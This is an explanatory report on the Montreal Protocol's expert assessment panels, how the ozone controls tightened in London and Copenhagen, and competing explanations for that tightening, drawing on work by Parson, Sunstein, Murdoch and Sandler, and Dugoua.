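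The Parties could reject TEAP's figure, but they could not edit its report. Jack Schick, a former US climate negotiator, pointed to this rule in a 2016 essay for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Governments can omit or qualify findings in the policy summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, but a government that dislikes TEAP's findings has to argue against them or make a decision that departs from them.

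Questions are settled more easily when less money is at stake. Canada asked TEAP to evaluate a patented method of destroying chemicals with a steam plasma arc. Approval would let countries leave chemicals destroyed this way out of their production figures. TEAP's chemicals committee found the method technically similar to others already approved and suggested that the Parties consider approving it for concentrated chemicals. Delegates forwarded a draft decision in July, and the Parties approved the method in November.

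### Why earlier studies found so little

Ten years before the first assessment, experts had thought that only much smaller cuts were possible. In 1979, the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, whatever the price. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Both studies used industry surveys and interviews, and a few industry experts took part in the Academy's study. People who wanted deeper cuts could not refute the figures because they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the companies' claims.

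Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002) argued that companies have little reason to lend their best engineers, who are among their most valuable assets, to officials who may restrict their business. Companies normally take part only when staying away would be politically risky. Even then, their experts tend to give advice too vague to use, or to insist that any change would be costly, difficult or dangerous.

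The 1979 and 1989 figures are not strictly comparable, so franker advice cannot account for the whole difference between them. The earlier studies covered one country, which had already made its easiest cut by banning most CFC sprays. The 1989 panel covered the whole world and could draw on another decade of technology. But Parson also relied on TEAP's later record. TEAP often reported that the Parties could cut further and faster than people had believed, and its judgements usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious.

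### Why the experts helped

When the technology panel began work in late 1988, governments had already agreed to halve CFC use, and many people were calling for deeper cuts, so companies that used CFCs in refrigerators, foams or electronics had to find replacements. The panel's working groups let their engineers work with engineers from other firms that had the same problem, and protected the firms from antitrust law, which normally limits such cooperation between competitors. According to Parson, even the largest firms could not have assembled as much expertise on their own.

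Companies took part mainly for this help with meeting the rules, but they also learned early which substitutes were working, which was useful to firms planning to buy substitutes or hoping to sell them. The engineers themselves enjoyed the prestige and the chance to work with leading specialists who were normally their competitors.

The organisers had designed the panel to attract such people. Most of the knowledge they needed was in private companies, so they created separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses, and recruited mainly from firms that used the chemicals. They excluded CFC producers from the first assessment, because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction, but admitted them from 1990. The panel could also consider technologies too new to have appeared in scientific journals. Tolba had set up the panels in a hurry, which also helped,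 because it left them free to choose their own members and methods with little political oversight.

A company that sends an engineer may still want to slant the advice. The organisers guarded against this by choosing people with overlapping knowledge but conflicting interests. Suppose one member of the solvents group works for a company selling a new cleaning fluid, another for a rival selling a water-based process, and a third for a maker of circuit boards. Both sellers want an early end to CFCs, but each wants the group to favour its own product. The circuit-board maker will have to pay if the ban comes before either product works. All three know the subject well enough to notice when another exaggerates, and each has a reason to object.

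The experts also changed what was feasible while assessing it. They solved practical problems, and many then persuaded others in their industries to adopt the solutions. Gary Taylor, a co-chair of the halons committee, also chaired international fire-protection organisations that had the authority to halt testing and training and to approve substitutes. According to Parson, companies consistently cut their use of the chemicals faster than the rules required.

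### When the method fails

Parson set out three conditions for the method to work:

1. The problem is hard enough for companies to need outside help, and narrow enough for a group of specialists to make real progress on it.
2. The organisers can find experts who know enough to check each other's claims and whose financial interests differ enough that they will do so.
3. Companies stand to gain enough to take part, but not so much that their experts spend the meetings competing for advantage.

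The third condition can fail in two ways. Some participants believed they could block further controls, so they had little reason to help. Those assessments attracted few serious experts and produced weak reports that others were more likely to challenge. In other cases, a finding could make or ruin particular firms, and their experts held back information. Jonathan Banks, former co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, says business interests also tried to dominate it, and the Parties restructured the committee.

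Parson compared more and less successful parts of TEAP's work, so the explanation doesn't depend on a single success. But the comparisons all come from one treaty, and readers have to rely on Parson's judgement of how strong each company's interests were.

Parson contrasted the panels' work with the IPCC's work on ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC used large teams, mostly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and organised them around broad themes instead of particular industries. Few company experts took part, and Parson found the results too general to be useful. In 2002 most companies paid nothing for their emissions, so they had little need for help reducing them.

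If Parson is right, governments that wait for good technical advice before they regulate may never get it, because regulation is what gets experts to take part. The first rule can be modest, as long as companies take it seriously and expect stricter ones to follow.

### Can the Parties trust experts whom industry pays?

Suely Carvalho, a former co-chair of TEAP, acknowledged that "one may question how affected industries could be objective". Industry supplied 47% of the people who worked on TEAP and its committees between 1989 and 2007. Experts' employers or sponsors pay them, while the treaty's budget covers little more than travel for those from developing and former communist countries. Some members have had a direct financial stake. For example, an environment manager at Arkema, a French company that made CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, served on two committees and disclosed stock options in the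 company.

In its 2007 history, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel replied that its recommendations on exemptions showed no such bias. With one exception, it had never recommended a larger exemption than a government had asked for. This is weak evidence, because the governments' requests may already have reflected what their industries wanted. The Parties' decisions are stronger evidence. They had never granted less than the panel recommended, so governments were at least as generous to users as the experts were.

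The history also quotes David Doniger calling TEAP's reports "the gold standard". His group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA over methyl bromide. But Doniger and several TEAP members served on the task force that wrote the history. Parson, writing from outside the panel, found that people rarely disputed its conclusions and that critics called it too timid about as often as too bold. If its estimates were too cautious, industry influence may be part of the reason, although engineers asked to guarantee a date have their own reasons to be cautious.

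Governments may be a greater problem than companies. They choose the panel's members, and a rule against taking instructions is hard to enforce when an expert works for the government that nominated them. TEAP reported in 2007 that it had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct among government employees and paid government consultants than among people from industry. Five of its past and present members had at some point led a national delegation or been its deputy head. The 2012 rules bar current representatives from serving on the panel and require members to disclose significant advice they give to governments about the treaty. The Parties have also asked governments to consult a published list of the skills TEAP lacks before nominating anyone.

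TEAP is slow to change its membership. Shiqiu Zhang, an expert from China who joined in 1997, was still a member in 2026. Six senior experts, including Zhang, were due for reappointment or replacement that year, although the rules provide for only two to four. Long service preserves experience, but it may make the panel less willing to change how it works. When TEAP reviewed its own structure, it asked its committees whether the Parties should reorganise them, and admitted to the United States in July 2026 that the committees' answers might be biased.

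### The 2026 assessment and the November decisions

The Parties chose the topics for the current assessment in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3* page. The Scientific Assessment Panel's part has four co-chairs, two from the United States and one each from Britain and Rwanda. Its authors held their final meeting in Geneva from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to NOAA, an updated guide for general readers should follow the full report in early 2027.

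TEAP's five committees write their contributions separately before the panel issues its own report. In November 2025, the committees updated the Parties on their progress (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). In 2027, about four years after the Parties chose the topics, the co-chairs of all three panels will combine the main findings in a synthesis report. TEAP's yearly reports cover newer developments in the meantime.

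The experts find this workload hard to sustain. In July 2026, TEAP told the Parties that it relied on more than 150 volunteers, that the treaty's scope kept growing, and that it was struggling to pay for in-person meetings. The Secretariat also expects the treaty's operating fund to fall below its required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes.

At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the Parties agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee. TEAP had proposed dividing it into two formal subcommittees, which is how its 40 members already worked. The methyl bromide and foams committees will have to report only every two years, unless the Parties need something sooner. TEAP will present its yearly progress report online, and some technical meetings will take place in person less often. That will save money and travel, but the experts will have fewer chances to question one another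 face to face.

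## How did the controls tighten in London and Copenhagen, and how long did each step take?

The Parties tightened the Protocol twice in its first four years, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. Each time they adopted adjustments to speed up the cuts in chemicals already on the list, and an amendment to add new chemicals to it. Many accounts call the whole result of each meeting "the London Amendment" or "the Copenhagen Amendment". For example, the Parties brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 by adjustment, but NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a chapter from the scientists' guide for general readers, credits the Copenhagen Amendment. Both sets of adjustments were in force within ten months. The London Amendment took about twenty-five months and the Copenhagen Amendment about nineteen, and each bound only the governments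 that had ratified it.

### The evidence before London

The case against CFCs rested on a prediction in 1987, but the following year the International Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who rechecked decades of measurements from ground stations, reported that ozone outside Antarctica had already fallen. After removing the effects of the seasons, the 11-year solar cycle and a cycle of tropical winds that takes about 28 months, the panel found that winter ozone had fallen by 2.3 to 6.2% between 1969 and 1986 in a band from the latitude of Cairo to that of central Norway. On average the loss was two to three times what the models had predicted, according to WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989).

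Other analysts reworked the same data with different statistical methods and found slightly smaller losses, averaging 3.2 to 4.0% over 17 years, compared with the panel's 4.4%. Nobody found a significant trend in summer.

The scientific panel planned its work around the treaty's review. Fourteen scientists met in London in November 1988 and agreed on the chapters, authors and dates. The authors wrote from January to June 1989, and reviewers met in Switzerland in July. By mid-November, the Parties' working group had the findings of all four panels in one document, UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989). This was thirteen months after the meeting in The Hague that set up the panels.

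The technology panel concluded from separate estimates for each use that the five listed CFCs could be cut by at least 95% by 2000. Foam makers could eliminate almost all their CFC use by 1995, and users of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, could stop using it entirely by 2000. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans already existed, except for some medical products. Most of the remaining demand would come from refrigeration and air conditioning built for CFCs, especially in cars still on the road. The experts disagreed about halons. Most thought a complete phase-out was possible by 2005, some expected a cut of at most 60% within five years, and others thought it was too early to set any schedule.

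The economists expected the first half of the CFC cut to cost little or nothing overall. The cost of the rest was harder to estimate, since the new substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They warned that a transition in much less than ten years would cost substantially more, because companies would have to scrap equipment early.

### Why faster cuts were not enough

The same document gave the Parties a reason to lengthen the list. The atmosphere then held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the Antarctic hole had appeared when the level was between 1.5 and 2. UNEP set out where chlorine would stand in 2050 under five policies, assuming that every country took part:

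| Policy | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| The 1987 limits | about 8 |
| Phase-out of CFCs | about 6 |
| Phase-out of CFCs, freeze on methyl chloroform | about 4.5 |
| Phase-out of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | about 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer and weaker HCFCs as substitutes | slightly below 3 |

Methyl chloroform is a cheap solvent that destroys only 10 to 16% as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. But factories made so much of it that it was contributing about as much to ozone loss at the time as CFC-11 or CFC-12. Neither methyl chloroform nor carbon tetrachloride was on the 1987 list, so an adjustment alone could have limited chlorine to 6 parts per billion at best, twice the 1989 level. The Parties needed an amendment to hold chlorine near its 1989 level.

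WMO tested a similar set of policies through 2060. A 95% cut in CFCs and halons still left 5.4 parts per billion of chlorine if the other chemicals kept increasing. Chlorine fell to 1.9 parts per billion, about the level at which the ozone hole first appeared, only if all the chemicals, including HCFCs, were phased out by 2000.

### What the Parties agreed in London

The London adjustments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a phase-out. Consumption had to fall to 50% of the 1986 level in 1995, 15% in 1997 and zero in 2000. Halons, which the original treaty had only frozen, had to fall by half in 1995 and to zero in 2000. The text is in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), from the US Marine Mammal Commission's collection of treaties.

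The amendment extended the controls to three more groups of chemicals. Parties had to phase out carbon tetrachloride and ten or so CFCs missing from the 1987 list by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005. The amendment also required Parties to report their HCFC use, without limiting it, and created a fund for developing countries.

The Parties went further than the technology panel on some chemicals and less far on others. The panel had found a 95% cut in CFCs feasible, but the Parties chose a complete phase-out. They also set a phase-out date for halons five years earlier than most of the panel's experts had, and allowed exemptions for essential uses to limit the risk. For methyl chloroform, they required a 70% cut by 2000, although the panel had found 90% feasible, possibly because many small firms relied on it as a cheap solvent that was fairly safe to handle.

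In London, thirteen governments, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, declared that they would give up the listed CFCs by 1997. The binding text required only an 85% cut by that year and a review of the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, and the parties acknowledged in the amendment that these countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from the industrial countries. China accepted the amendment in June 1991 and India a year later.

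The London schedule was also briefly looser than the original. The 1987 text required a 20% cut in CFCs from July 1993. The Parties replaced that step with much larger cuts from 1995 on, so a country could keep consuming as much as in 1986 until the end of 1994.

### From the 1991 assessments to Copenhagen

The panels reported again in less than four years. In 1991 the scientists found significant ozone losses in spring and summer as well as winter, at middle latitudes in both hemispheres. The spring and summer losses mattered for health because the sun is stronger then and people spend more time outdoors. The technology panel now thought that industrial countries could give up virtually all the listed chemicals between 1995 and 1997, if substitutes such as HCFCs were available in quantity. According to *Global Efforts to Recover Ozone*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science,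 the new research showed that even the London phase-out would not reverse the loss.

A NOAA list that shows each assessment alongside the treaty changes also includes a 1992 special report on the pesticide methyl bromide. The Parties added methyl bromide to the treaty that November.

Politicians had begun to use the scientists' measure of chlorine. Three weeks before the Copenhagen meeting, the British MP Chris Smith asked the government what maximum level of chlorine it would accept as a condition for signing, and for how many years it would accept levels above 2 and 3 parts per billion. Hansard (1992) records that the minister named no figure but promised to press for the earliest possible phase-out.

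In Copenhagen the Parties used adjustments to bring every London phase-out date forward by four to nine years. These adjustments also covered the chemicals added in London, although the London Amendment had been in force for only about fifteen weeks. In return, the Parties could now permit essential uses of all these chemicals after their phase-out dates, which the London text had allowed only for halons.

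The Copenhagen Amendment froze methyl bromide from 1995, except for treating goods in quarantine or before shipment. It banned hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), relatives of the halons, from 1996. It also capped HCFCs from 1996 and reduced them to 65% of the cap in 2004, 35% in 2010, 10% in 2015, 0.5% in 2020 and zero in 2030.

The long HCFC schedule reflected a dilemma that the panels had described in 1989. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, but much less than CFCs do, and industry needed them to replace CFCs quickly. UNEP had calculated that using HCFCs would barely delay the ozone layer's recovery if countries stopped between 2030 and 2050.

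The table below gives the limits for industrial countries. A year on its own means consumption had to be zero from 1 January of that year, apart from any exemptions. The dates agreed in 1990 and 1992 come from the treaty texts reprinted by UNEP and in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

| Chemical group | 1987 text | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
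|---|---|---|---|
| Five original CFCs | 50% cut from July 1998 | 2000 (adjustment) | 1996 (adjustment) |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1992 | 2000 (adjustment) | 1994 (adjustment) |
| Other CFCs | No limit | 2000 (amendment) | 1996 (adjustment) |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | 2000 (amendment) | 1996 (adjustment) |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | 2005 (amendment) | 1996 (adjustment) |
| HCFCs | No limit | Reporting only (amendment) | 2030 (amendment) |
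| HBFCs | No limit | No limit | 1996 (amendment) |
| Methyl bromide | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 (amendment) |

Developing countries did not have to follow the faster Copenhagen dates. The Parties left their dates to a later review, and in Vienna in 1995 they gave these countries ten years beyond the London dates, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). That gave them until 2010 for CFCs and halons and until 2015 for methyl chloroform. An adjustment binds every Party, but it can set different limits for different groups.

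### How long the legal steps took

| Decision | Agreed | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | about 8 months |
| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | about 25 months |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | about 10 months |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | about 19 months |

The delay before each adjustment took effect included the treaty's six-month notice period. The rest was the time the United Nations took to send the notice, which the treaty requires it to do "forthwith". Counting back six months from the dates the adjustments took effect puts the notice about ten weeks after the London meeting and about four months after the Copenhagen meeting.

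An amendment takes effect only after enough governments ratify it. The Copenhagen Amendment was due to enter into force on 1 January 1994 if twenty Parties had ratified it by then, and otherwise ninety days after the twentieth ratification. Only fourteen had ratified it by the end of 1993. Canada became the twentieth on 16 March 1994, and the amendment entered into force in June, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1994).

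The *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (Council of the European Communities, 1991) notes that the Parties had adopted both an amendment and an adjustment in London, and that "only the amendment needs to be approved". By then the adjustment had been in force for nine months.

The halon ban and 75% cut in CFCs agreed in Copenhagen both began on 1 January 1994, just over three months after the adjustments entered into force. If these cuts had needed ratification and had taken as long as the amendment to enter into force, they would not have been legally binding on anyone until more than five months after their start date. The Parties would probably have had to choose later dates.

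Many Parties ratified the Copenhagen Amendment only after it had entered into force. Japan ratified it in December 1994, the European Union in November 1995, and China and India in 2003. Russia took until December 2005 and Kazakhstan until June 2011, more than eighteen years after the meeting, according to the United Nations list. When the HCFC cap began on 1 January 1996, about 50 of the eventual 197 Parties had ratified the amendment.

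The harm from these delays varied by country. They had little effect on HCFC controls in China and India, because the limits for developing countries were not due to begin until 2016. Russia, as an industrial country, went almost ten years without being bound by the HCFC limits that its counterparts had accepted. Some of the latest ratifications came from states that did not exist in 1992, such as South Sudan. All four amendments adopted in the 1990s reached universal ratification in 2014, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

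The legal steps still took less than half of the total time. For the London adjustments, the assessment took thirteen months after the panels were set up, the negotiations took another seven and a half, and entry into force took eight more. The first new cut in CFCs was due almost four years after that, in 1995, until the Parties moved it to an earlier date in Copenhagen. Companies needed that time to change their products and equipment.

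### How much each tightening mattered

NOAA compares the versions of the treaty by the total chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone, giving bromine more weight. Without a treaty, and with emissions growing by 3% a year, the total would have reached nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s. The 1987 limits and the London changes slow the growth substantially but do not stop it. Copenhagen is the first version under which the total falls in the long run, and the later adjustments and amendments make it fall further.

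The scientists drew most of these curves in 2007, with knowledge that the negotiators lacked. The curves assume that all countries comply. The no-treaty curve also assumes that no government or company would have cut back on its own, which probably exaggerates the treaty's effect. The comparison between London and Copenhagen does not depend on that assumption.

London's result looks worse here than in the 1989 calculations, in which phasing out CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform was enough to hold chlorine steady. This is probably partly because the London texts set no limits on HCFCs or methyl bromide and gave developing countries ten more years.

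The schedules themselves give another measure. Add up how much of the five original CFCs an industrial country could consume from 1993 to 1999, in multiples of its 1986 consumption and leaving out exemptions:

- 1987 text: half a year at 100%, five years at 80% and a year and a half at 50%, or 5.25
- London: two years at 100%, two at 50% and three at 15%, or 3.45
- Copenhagen: one year at 100% and two at 25%, or 1.5

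Through 1999, the London changes cut permitted consumption by 1.8 years' worth, and the Copenhagen changes cut it by almost two more. The gap between the original treaty and the later versions keeps growing after 1999, because the 1987 text would have allowed half of the 1986 amount every year indefinitely.

In 1989 UNEP estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the existing rate would add about five years to the time chlorine needed to fall below 2 parts per billion. By that estimate, and with industrial countries accounting for at least 80% of consumption, the Copenhagen cut in CFCs brought recovery forward by eight to ten years compared with London. The figure is rough because it assumes that companies would have used their full allowances and that the CFCs would soon have escaped into the air.

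### The later adjustments, and why they became rarer

In Vienna in 1995, the Parties turned the methyl bromide freeze for industrial countries into a phase-out by 2010, and in Montreal in 1997 they moved the deadline up to 2005. In 1995 they also set the first methyl bromide limit for developing countries, a freeze starting in 2002, and in 1997 they added a phase-out date of 2015.

In Beijing in 1999, the Parties agreed to phase out an allowance dating from 1987. It let factories in industrial countries keep making CFCs for developing countries after their own phase-out, up to 15% of their 1986 output. The Beijing adjustments based the allowance on what each country had made for that purpose from 1995 to 1997 and reduced it to zero by 2010. UNEP's collection includes the texts of all three rounds of adjustments.

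The next adjustment came eight years later, in Montreal in 2007, and dealt with HCFCs. Under the 1995 terms, developing countries could increase their use freely until 2016, when a freeze would begin at their 2015 level, and could keep using HCFCs until 2040. A country that expanded its use before 2015 would therefore have received a higher limit. The Parties moved the freeze to 2013 and brought the end of nearly all production forward to 2030. Industrial countries had to end nearly all production by 2020. NOAA puts the gain at about a decade and notes that the adjustment also reduced warming, because HCFCs are greenhouse gases.

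UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists only one round since 2007, the minor changes agreed in Quito in 2018. The gaps between rounds were two or three years in the 1990s, then eight years, then eleven. The procedure itself was no slower, since the 2007 adjustments entered into force in 2008 and the Quito ones in June 2019.

The simplest explanation is that the Parties ran out of limits to tighten. By the end of 1999 every major group had a phase-out date, and for most of them that date had already passed in industrial countries, so the limit there was zero and could not be lowered. The Parties could still shorten the developing countries' schedules, and in 2007 they did so for HCFCs, which had by far the longest schedule.

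Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, credit the faster schedules to innovations that let the Parties revise their estimates of how quickly industry could replace the old chemicals. Several of these writers took part in the work. Once companies had replaced most of those chemicals, technology also produced fewer surprises, so the Parties had less reason to change the dates.

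An adjustment also could not address the main remaining problem, HFCs, because they were not on the list. The Parties had to negotiate an amendment, and they spent six years in discussions before agreeing in 2015 on how to proceed. The amendment they adopted in 2016 sets HFC limits that fall over about three decades, so the Parties again have schedules they could speed up by adjustment.

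## Did the design cause the tightening, or would it have happened anyway?

Between 1990 and 1999 the Parties tightened the ozone treaty five times, as its designers had hoped. But cutting CFCs was also in rich countries' economic interest, the largest producer had its own reasons to stop making them, and countries outside the treaty faced a trade ban. Any of these might have brought deeper cuts even without review dates, expert panels or a quick way to adjust the limits. The order of events rules out the simplest version of each explanation, but it does not show how much each contributed.

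### What the design explains

Parson and Andersen et al. both attribute the tightening to a treaty that started small and was revised as knowledge improved. In their view, the review date forces governments to decide, the panels tell them what is feasible, and an adjustment makes the result binding on every party. The timing fits this view, since the London meeting took place in the year of the first scheduled review and the Copenhagen meeting in the year the London text had set for the next one. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that adjustments allowed deep changes sooner than ratification would have.

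The adjustments took effect about 17 months before the amendment in the London round and about nine months before in the Copenhagen round, and they also bound Parties that were slow to ratify the amendments. This greater speed and coverage does not show that governments accepted tighter limits because adjusting was easy. The same governments also adopted amendments at both meetings, so they were willing to tighten the treaty through the slower process too.

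The reviews and panels may have made governments more willing to act, but evidence from other sources also moved them. Andersen and colleagues say that a journal article by Guus Velders and colleagues on the treaty's climate benefits motivated the faster HCFC phase-out of 2007. The Parties did not need a panel report to start that round, but they already had a procedure for acting on the evidence.

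### Were deep cuts in rich countries' own interest?

Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) explains the treaty mainly by what the United States stood to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the effects of the original 50% cut by comparing three cases: no controls anywhere, the United States acting alone, and the whole treaty in operation. Monetary values are in 1985 dollars.

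| | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would have gained the United States little more than a delay, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. Even so, the estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, which the EPA projected as far ahead as 2165, so the total depends heavily on how much weight an analyst gives to people not yet born. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of the article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable, but Sunstein's argument depends only on officials having believed the numbers. In 1987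 the Reagan administration was divided over how far to go, and a similar study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute in favour of strong controls.

Self-interest explains the years before that less well. The national interest in avoiding skin cancer was much the same in 1980, when the EPA proposed to freeze CFC uses other than sprays and American industry blocked it. In 1982, members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned CFC sprays. Self-interest led to action only once officials thought the danger was larger and the cost smaller.

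That change in beliefs could also explain the later tightening. By 1990 scientists had found ozone loss outside Antarctica, so the expected benefits of a phase-out were larger. A phase-out was also expected to cost less because substitutes were reaching the market. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have wanted tighter limits. But governments learned much of this from the panels, which were part of the treaty's design, so self-interest and design partly overlap as explanations.

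Sunstein's comparison with climate change is harder for supporters of the design to answer. The 1992 climate treaty also began as a framework and has regular scientific assessments. Yet the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission limits under the treaty, because prominent studies put the American costs far above the American benefits. Expert assessments and a framework for adding limits were not enough to persuade the largest emitter of the time to accept what it saw as a bad bargain.

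### Did governments only promise what they would have done anyway?

A stronger version of the argument is that the first limits changed nothing. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested it with data on the cuts countries made in their CFC emissions in the late 1980s. The ozone layer is a pure public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whether or not it helps to protect the layer. If each country does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing, the result is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. In this model, contributions should rise almost in a straight line with national income, once differences in countries' preferences are taken out.

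Murdoch and Sandler found nearly that pattern. Richer countries had cut more, roughly in proportion to income, and the fit became linear after Murdoch and Sandler removed possible outliers. Political and civil freedom also helped predict the cuts, as did distance from the equator, though only weakly. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting alone. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), they had written that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

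The main objection concerns the data, which came from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. According to Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, many of the figures were estimates the institute had used to fill gaps, and the estimation method itself seems to have created a link between income and cuts.

For example, suppose an analyst knows only that two countries together emitted 100 tonnes one year and 80 in a later year, and splits each total between them in proportion to national income. If one country's income is four times the other's, the analyst will estimate that its emissions fell from 80 tonnes to 64 and the other's from 20 to 16. The estimated cuts, 16 and 4 tonnes, are exactly proportional to income, whatever the two countries really did.

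Wagner found that the imputed data showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP, and that the straight-line relationship disappeared when the UNEP figures were used. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied that the institute's data were the right ones to use because policymakers had responded to the information available at the time. They added that the UNEP figures could also be misleading, since big producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories.

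The reply defends the choice of data, but the result still depends on that choice. Governments were also already negotiating limits by the late 1980s, so cuts made then may have been early compliance. Sunstein, who relies on the 1997 study, concedes in a footnote that many of the reductions might not have occurred without the treaty's approaching obligations. Even if the study is right, it covers only the period of the first, modest limits, so it cannot show that countries would have given up CFCs altogether by 1996 on their own.

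Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used data on about 30 countries over the 13 years ending in 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed with income when no treaty was in force. Production rose until income reached about $16,000 a person in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Most of the world was far below that level. They projected this pattern forward and found that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the Protocol. The projection is probably too high, because it assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before scientists proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

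World CFC production was rising before the treaty. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, report that output of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987. Their explanation is that some producers expected a treaty and raised output to secure a higher baseline, which would leave them a larger allowance after a percentage cut. They had separate figures only for the United States and for the rest of the world combined, so the evidence is thin. If they are right, the growth before 1987 was partly an effect of the coming treaty and overstates how much production would have grown without one.

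### DuPont and the market for substitutes

DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest CFC producer, had for years called the case against CFCs speculative. In 1986 it endorsed an international freeze, and about three months before the treaty talks began, a coalition of some 500 American producers and users also accepted international limits. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. If it had decided to leave the market anyway, the later treaty changes may only have followed that decision.

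| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1981 | Producers stop research on CFC substitutes |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| 1986 | DuPont restarts its research and supports a freeze |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | Scientists link the ozone hole to CFCs; DuPont announces its phase-out |
| October 1988 | UNEP sets up the four expert panels |
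| July 1989 | The economic panel completes its first report |
| June 1990 | The Parties agree in London to phase out CFCs |

The panels cannot have caused DuPont's decision, since they did not yet exist. UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) is dated 26 July, sixteen months after the announcement. The treaty was not yet in force either, but governments had signed it six months before the announcement, and it already contained the review dates. DuPont could reasonably expect the limits to tighten once the science became clearer.

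DuPont's motives are still uncertain. Sunstein lists several likely ones: CFCs were not especially profitable, the company's reputation was at risk, and American firms had an advantage in developing replacements. DeSombre adds that American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same. All of these motives except reputation depend at least partly on regulation. A substitute that costs more than a CFC has few buyers until a government restricts the CFC.

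Some European officials suspected that American companies already had substitutes and were keeping them secret. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. Both counts were low and almost flat before 1987, then rose steeply. To account for general growth in chemical research, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone.

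From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. A second method, which treated all the substitutes as one group and built a weighted comparison for it, gave an increase of about 135%. Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually and that the increase became statistically clear in 1989. This is evidence against the idea that companies had been hiding finished work, because they should have rushed to patent it before their rivals as soon as governments signed the treaty.

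Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, but they still had to find out whether the substances were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to redesign equipment around them. Producers had dropped that work around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

Dugoua also proposes a way for a modest treaty to lead to a strict one. The first cuts in CFCs were cheap, because users could recycle the chemicals or waste less of them. Deeper cuts needed new molecules and were expensive. A small but binding cut led companies to expect a growing market for substitutes, so they did the research, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made it easier for governments to agree on. This supports the case for starting small and strengthening later.

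The patent study's estimate combines the effects of the signing, the ratifications, the London and Copenhagen changes and the national laws that followed, so it cannot show which part of the treaty mattered. The comparison with other pollutants also cannot remove the effect of the scientific proof of March 1988, because that news concerned only CFCs. But Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for substitutes that never reached consumer products, so pressure from shoppers was probably not the main cause.

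National taxes also changed the market. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs and similar chemicals at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by their ozone-depleting potential, and by 1995 the rate had reached $5.35. DeSombre reports that many of these chemicals then cost three times what they would have without the tax. Some writers credit the tax more than the treaty's limits for the phase-out, although DeSombre doubts that the United States would have imposed the tax without the treaty.

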